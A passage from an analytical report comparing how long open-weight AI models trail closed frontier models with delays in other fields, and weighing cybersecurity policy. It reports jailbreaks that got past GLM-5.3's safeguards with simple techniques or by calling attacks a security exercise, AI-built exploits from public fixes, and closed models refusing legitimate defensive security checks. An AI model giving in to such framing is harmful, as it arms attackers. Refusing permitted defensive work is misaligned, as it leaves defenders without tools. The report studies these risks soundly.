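| The discoverer has the result | Outsiders can read or use it | 3.5 months (Mythos Preview to Fable 5), about 7 months (GPT-4) | 19 days (Higgs boson at CMS), 5 months (first gravitational wave), roughly 3 years (median NIH-funded trial), almost 28 years (GCHQ's cryptography) |
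| The discoverer has the result | Someone else achieves it | at most about 8 months (Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 4 years (Soviet atomic bomb, with help from spies), almost 7 years (idea of public-key cryptography) |
| The original is available on its owner's terms | Someone else offers an alternative | 4 to 6 months (average for early 2026) | 4 months (AlphaFold 3, for universities), at most 2 years (Celera's genes), 12 to 14 years (generic drugs in the US) |
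| Evidence that it works is public | Half of those who could benefit use it | no comparable figure | 15 years (average of five cancer-control practices) |

Most of these entries are single cases, so they show how widely the delays vary rather than what is typical of a field.

The first row probably understates AI's lag relative to medicine's. The three-year figure for medical trials accounts for unpublished trials, while the two AI figures cover only released models. The median lag for all models could be much longer.

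In the second row, the Soviet test marks when another government, rather than the public, had the bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is a second company reaching the same level, which can happen without either company releasing its weights. That may have happened well before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is one reason the eight months is a maximum.

The 12 to 14 years for generic drugs reflect patent law rather than the difficulty of copying the drugs. Celera's genes and AlphaFold 3 are closer to open-weight models because rivals could start work at once. But AlphaFold 3 is an AI model, so its four-month lag is better evidence about AI than about biology.

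The last AI cell has no figure because the answer depends on what counts as use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a study in which 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Most people used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Medical studies count patients who actually get a treatment, so the share of working hours is the closer comparison, and in 2024 it was far below half.

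### Comparisons to reject

The 17 years often given for medicine can't be compared directly with the four months for AI, because the medical figure ends when half of patients get the treatment, while the AI figure ends when one downloadable model reaches the required score, even if nobody uses it. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show that AI spreads 51 times as fast. Only the first year or so of the 17, before a journal publishes the study, resembles the internal lead in the AI figures.

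The wait for data from the Large Hadron Collider is also a poor match for the open-weight lag. Outside physicists wait ten years or more for all the data, but they can already read the results based on it. The counterpart in AI is training data, which most developers of open-weight models never publish.

### Dividing the lag by the speed of progress

AI changes more in a month than heart medicine does. One way to correct for this is to divide each lag by the time its field takes to double on some scale, which gives how many doublings behind outsiders are.

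For AI, the scale can be the length of task that a model completes half the time, which METR calls its time horizon. Mozilla, whose lag of 4.4 months comes from METR's data, found that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months:

4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The best closed models can therefore do tasks about 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so a model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven hours.

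The factor depends on the trend. METR (2026) published its own doubling times in January, and they are shorter for more recent periods:

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 4.4 months | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Mozilla, closed models | 5.5 months | 0.8 | 1.74 |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 1.5 | 2.8 |

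The bottom row may exaggerate the difference. A lag in months depends on the assumed trend as well as the models' results, so a faster trend gives a shorter lag for the same results. For example, if closed models lead by a factor of 1.74 and double every 89 days, open-weight models are 71 days behind.

Mozilla also found that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast deserves little confidence because the log of new measurements in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists only a handful of open-weight models up to May 2026, the latest from November 2025.

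### How far to trust the factor of 1.74

The ratio between two horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that stretches all horizons equally does not change it. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the others, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

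However, equal ratios of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Seven and 12 hours are both above the two-to-30-minute range, so the factor of 1.74 probably reflects a real difference in difficulty.

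Mozilla draws too sharp a line when it concludes that either kind of model will do for jobs under eight hours and that neither will for jobs over 12. A model can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon and succeed at longer ones. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and gets mixed results on the rest.

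Time horizons are also shorter in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the data come from two closed developers, they cannot show whether horizons shrink more for open-weight models than for closed ones on messy work.

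If the frontier speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months covers more progress. If all closed models sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic's have, their doubling time would fall from 5.5 months to about 2.75, and a lag of 4.4 months would mean a factor of three. Such a change might be hard to detect. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

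### Bombs, telescopes and beta blockers

Nuclear weapons have no obvious doubling time, but they came in generations. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, a little over seven years after its first atomic bomb. If that gap is one generation, the Soviet Union's four years to match the atomic bomb were 0.56 of a generation. Open-weight developers took 4.8 months to match the first closed model of the agentic era, or 2.9 closed releases by Cloutier and colleagues' count. Counting each closed release as a generation, the Soviet lag was ten times as long in months but a fifth as long in generations.

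These generations differ in size. A hydrogen bomb can be hundreds of times as powerful as an early atomic bomb, while a new closed model may be only slightly better than the last. The early history of the bomb also includes only one such interval, which is not enough to calculate a rate. Even so, the Soviet Union matched the newest kind of American weapon, whereas open-weight developers usually match a model that its maker has already replaced.

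Astronomy runs on a more regular schedule. The Webb telescope's observing rounds are yearly, and its data usually stay proprietary for 12 months, so outsiders are about one round behind. An astronomer who needs another team's data to plan a follow-up observation misses roughly one chance to apply.

Medicine as a whole has no sound measure of its rate of progress. Treatments don't double in effectiveness on any schedule, and a count of new drugs would give a cure the same weight as a minor variation on an existing drug. Measuring the lag in years is also more informative for many treatments. If a drug prevents deaths after heart attacks, patients who go without it lose about as much in the tenth year after the trial as in the first, however fast other research is moving.

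### Drugs are tested before sale

Companies test a new drug on people for about 7.5 years before it goes on sale, and those tests can reveal a danger before most patients encounter it. Developers can publish weights without comparable testing. Z.ai chose to spend two weeks testing GLM-5.3 and strengthening its safeguards. Part of the difference between the medical and AI delays therefore comes from a safety check that AI lacks, rather than from inefficiency in medicine.

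Mistakes are also harder to undo. A regulator can order a dangerous drug off the market, but nobody can recall released weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

Another reason generic drugs are a poor analogy is that a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, while an open-weight model is usually a separate product that reaches a similar score. It is more like a second company's drug for the same disease, which may work for some patients and not for others. Kimi K3 is an exception, because Moonshot published the weights of the same model it had been selling for ten days.

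### Weights are the instrument

Releasing a model's weights transfers much more ability than publishing a paper, because anyone who downloads the weights can put new questions to the model. A physics paper gives readers a finding but not the machine that produced it. Readers of the LIGO papers, for example, cannot point a detector at a new part of the sky.

Physics is often more open to outside checking than open-weight AI, though. Outsiders can reanalyse LIGO's public data, but they can't check how a model was trained from its weights alone.

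### Would nuclear-style controls work?

People were quick to compare AI with nuclear technology, according to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The article said the analogy offered some lessons but also noted differences.

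The comparison with nuclear weapons is still common. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how experts and officials use the Manhattan Project, the brief American nuclear monopoly and Cold War deterrence to think about superintelligence. It leaves open whether the analogy fits.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Arguello applies lessons from nuclear non-proliferation to open-weight models and argues that safety work focuses on accidental failures and leaves deliberate misuse largely unaddressed. Open-weight models near the frontier have no "kill switches", so a developer cannot stop a malicious user.

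Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a policy for AI. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, that states and rich organisations can easily afford to train a leading model, and that costs keep falling for everyone else. A government would therefore have to monitor a growing number of smaller data centres, and a single leak of weights could defeat the effort. To counter biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment rather than AI models, which also works against attackers who don't use AI.

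The Soviet case supports part of each argument. Groves's control of uranium slowed the Soviet Union even though it already had good intelligence about the bomb. In AI, the closest equivalent to uranium is the computing power needed for training, and US export controls on chips work on the same principle. These controls can delay a rival's model, but once the rival publishes the weights, anyone can copy them without using a scarce resource and needs chips only to run them.

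Arguello's point about kill switches is a good reason to be careful before a release, but it also means that non-proliferation can do less afterwards. Inspectors can count nuclear fuel and visit factories, but they would have no way to count the copies of a downloaded file.

Falling costs make any fixed level of ability easier to reach, but they help less in catching up with the frontier, because the leaders' budgets keep growing. Controls on computing power could therefore still slow the spread of each new level, though judging by the lags in 2026, probably by months rather than years.

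### Does slow adoption make the lag unimportant?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use the product, each with its own speed limit. Electric generators, for instance, had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

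They find that adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts things about individuals, such as their risk of committing a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

One of their medical examples shows why hospitals have reason to be careful. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on diagnoses doctors had already made.

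Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate this view for a period of faster progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still think people and institutions will set the pace of change. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials, not drug discovery, could hold up AI's benefits in medicine. Unlike many sceptics, they want to find out whether drug testing can become faster.

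*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, agrees that adoption is slow, especially where safety matters. But it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's impact.

Both sides could be right about adoption without changing the open-weight lag, because a developer can match a model that hardly anyone uses yet. Slow adoption matters for the last row of the table, since AI tools in hospitals may well take as long as other medical innovations to reach half of patients, even if the models behind them are free to download within months.

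Slow adoption also wouldn't prevent one important use of AI, building better AI, because only the company that made the model has to adopt it. The company doesn't need to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate this way.

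Kapoor and colleagues are less convinced, because they see AI improving mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR is also cautious about its evidence from Anthropic, and notes that much of what the company redacted has several plausible interpretations.

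## What is the lag worth to defenders, and what does waiting cost everyone else?

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can prepare for the day when anyone can download it. In 2026, companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used that time to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws. Fixing them was slower, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no recorded fix when a model of similar ability came out with open weights. But the lag also hurts researchers, smaller firms and whole countries, who wait for tools most of them would use harmlessly.

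### The argument for buying time

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner's argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A government that wants to follow the most advanced AI can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to build every year, so keeping it from criminals means watching more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

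She therefore prefers a limited delay that society uses well. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, pay for defensive software and plan for recovery after large attacks. They could also lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

For Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the buffer lasted about 143 days, from the announcement on April 7 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around August 28. Anthropic's staff had an early version 42 days before the announcement, so a prompt warning could have given outsiders up to 42 more days without delaying any model. (The end date assumes that the two models are comparable. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) gives one result that supports this: GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.)

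Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what people could do with the time. They divide the path to harm into steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restricting a model acts on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, for example by hiding staff contact details from people who send fraudulent emails.
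- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to spot those emails.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with spare equipment and rapid repair plans.

They add that adaptation makes open release safer, so a society that prepares well needs less delay.

AISI uses the narrower term "preparation time" for the period in which defenders have the most capable closed systems and attackers don't yet have an equivalent without safeguards. By this definition, the lag helps only defenders who can get access to those systems. Toner also warns that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. Lags of four to seven months for hacking capabilities make that a serious possibility.

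### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Within about six weeks, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

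Outsiders can't see how many of these flaws the partners fixed, because companies often repair their own software quietly, but outsiders can follow the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. The table's May figures come from Anthropic and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

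| | May 22 | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Known fixes | 97 | at least 202 | 629 |

The September column shows that about 11 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, roughly 2,100 reported flaws had no recorded fix. The true number was probably lower, because Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger, which misses many repairs. In November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. The dashboard includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*.

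Even by the dashboard's count, the number of reports without a known fix rose from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Not all of them describe real flaws, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, many to maintainers who had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

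Findings also waited before being reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through that process. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because nobody had time to report them. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By convention, the finder of a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing it. Only the first 53 of the 143 days were early enough for a report to give the maintainer the full 90 days before August 28. A maintainer who received a report after May 30 could have kept to the convention and still had an open flaw on August 28. However, serious flaws took only two weeks to fix on average once maintainers dealt with them.

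VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the project was overhyped. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. That could mean the flaws were never very dangerous, or that defenders fixed them in time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic asks people to trust data they can't check. The ledger only partly resolves this, because it shows only a coded fingerprint of each finding until the details are revealed much later.

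Careful checking seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that verifies every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's reports.

### When a fix tells attackers where to look

A fix protects people only after they install it. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw.

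In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A beginner could not have repeated the whole project for $1,000, because the researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. They spent about as much again on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but those failed.

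The most recent attacks also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed in late October. The fix should make further attacks of this kind harder.

Anthropic had already demonstrated the problem with Mythos Preview. The new finding is that people can now do the same with a model that no company monitors. This also complicates the value of Glasswing, because every published fix can help attackers until users install it. Anthropic's count of fixes doesn't measure how many people have installed them.

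Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

### Did the restrictions keep tools from the wrong people?

Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals had reason to avoid closed models because the companies keep records of what their users do. GLM-5.2 removed that risk in June 2026, since attackers could run it privately and train it to accept any request. At the time, most defenders had no access to Mythos.

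Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that wide access should favour defenders because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers gain less because they could already break into almost any organisation.

Two reported cases support this complaint. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models refused to help. The newsletter column *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar refusal when a team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its own software.

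Glasswing's results only partly support Saxe. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a model without Mythos's restrictions, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies repairing their own code. Wider access would probably help organisations like these. But volunteer projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and giving more people a better tool for finding flaws would increase the number.

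There is still little evidence of actual attacks using open-weight models. According to Blog Donweb, Lambert wrote on October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. A wave of severe flaws later that month, which some called "Black October", led Lambert (2026) to re-examine his support for open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, though he thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. At the end of November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed many recent breaches, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. A breach or a newly disclosed flaw doesn't show whether attackers used an AI model, or which one.

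### The costs for everyone else

Scientists who use a closed model may be unable to repeat their own experiments, because the company can change or withdraw it. A downloaded model stays the same. Some safety research also needs access to the weights, for example to study a model's internal workings or to alter the weights and see how its behaviour changes. AISI's Model Transparency team does some work of this kind. Outside researchers can do it only on open-weight models, which may lack the newest abilities of the models companies are deploying.

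No one has measured how much research this prevents. The closest estimate comes from genetics, where Celera's restrictions reduced later work on its genes by about 20 to 30 percent. That figure may not apply to AI, because scientists can still query a closed model, which is enough for many experiments.

For businesses and governments, the risk is losing access to a model they depend on. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, customers everywhere lost the model for 19 days. A hospital or ministry with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. Depending on a few suppliers also gives those suppliers power over prices and permitted uses.

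Restrictions built into a model have drawbacks too. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing a model's knowledge about viruses, which might hinder a terrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

The best case for openness is that determined attackers will get these abilities within months anyway, so a long restriction mostly holds back people who would obey it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that they can't confine offensive AI to well-meaning users. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with enriched uranium as a bottleneck.

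The main reply is that no one can take back openly released weights if defenders turn out to need another six months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3's announcement that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His company sells closed models, but that doesn't change the fact that an open release is permanent. The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders would use extra months to make repairs, and each can cite evidence from Glasswing.

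### What five policies do to the lag

| Policy | Effect on when anyone can download the ability | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | unknown | about 143 days' head start for the first partners |
| Z.ai's hold on GLM-5.3's weights | about 14 days later | about 14 days' head start for its security partners |
| Registration of users | no direct effect | shorter wait for those who qualify |
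| Government testing before release | later by the length of the test, if it covers open weights | earlier warning, if the results are public |
| Limits on Chinese models in the US | none | longer wait for those who must comply |

Restricted release has the best evidence behind it, since the partners found and fixed serious flaws before a comparable open-weight model existed. It may also have slowed rivals by keeping the model's answers from them, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

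Z.ai's two-week hold was long enough to fix one serious flaw at the average pace. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, but without knowing how many were fixed, we can't tell what the hold achieved. The hold was also meant to strengthen the model's safeguards, but it seems to have failed at that. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, got past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Ament and colleagues, who don't work for a competitor, met no refusals when they described their attacks as a security exercise.

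Registration is meant to address Saxe's complaint while keeping records of who does what. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. The number of flaws fixed by the newly admitted users would be the useful measure, but Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show it separately.

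Government testing can affect a model's release only if it happens beforehand. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights came out, so it could inform defenders but not the decision to release the model. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, although nothing suggests that Moonshot would have waited if the results had been worrying.

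Some people in Washington want to go further. Leading AI companies or their supporters press the government a few times a year to ban open-weight models, according to a source quoted by Axios and repeated by Lawfare. The House committee chairs who investigated American use of Chinese models made a narrower proposal, to bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Such a ban could protect against hidden faults in the models or dependence on a foreign supplier. It wouldn't lengthen the open-weight lag, because the files would remain online and criminals would ignore the rule. Organisations that obeyed it would fall further behind the closed frontier. By Raschka's figures for December 3, the best American open-weight model trailed it by 84 days more than the best Chinese one did. The chairs also want the United States to build better open models, which would narrow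 that gap if it worked.
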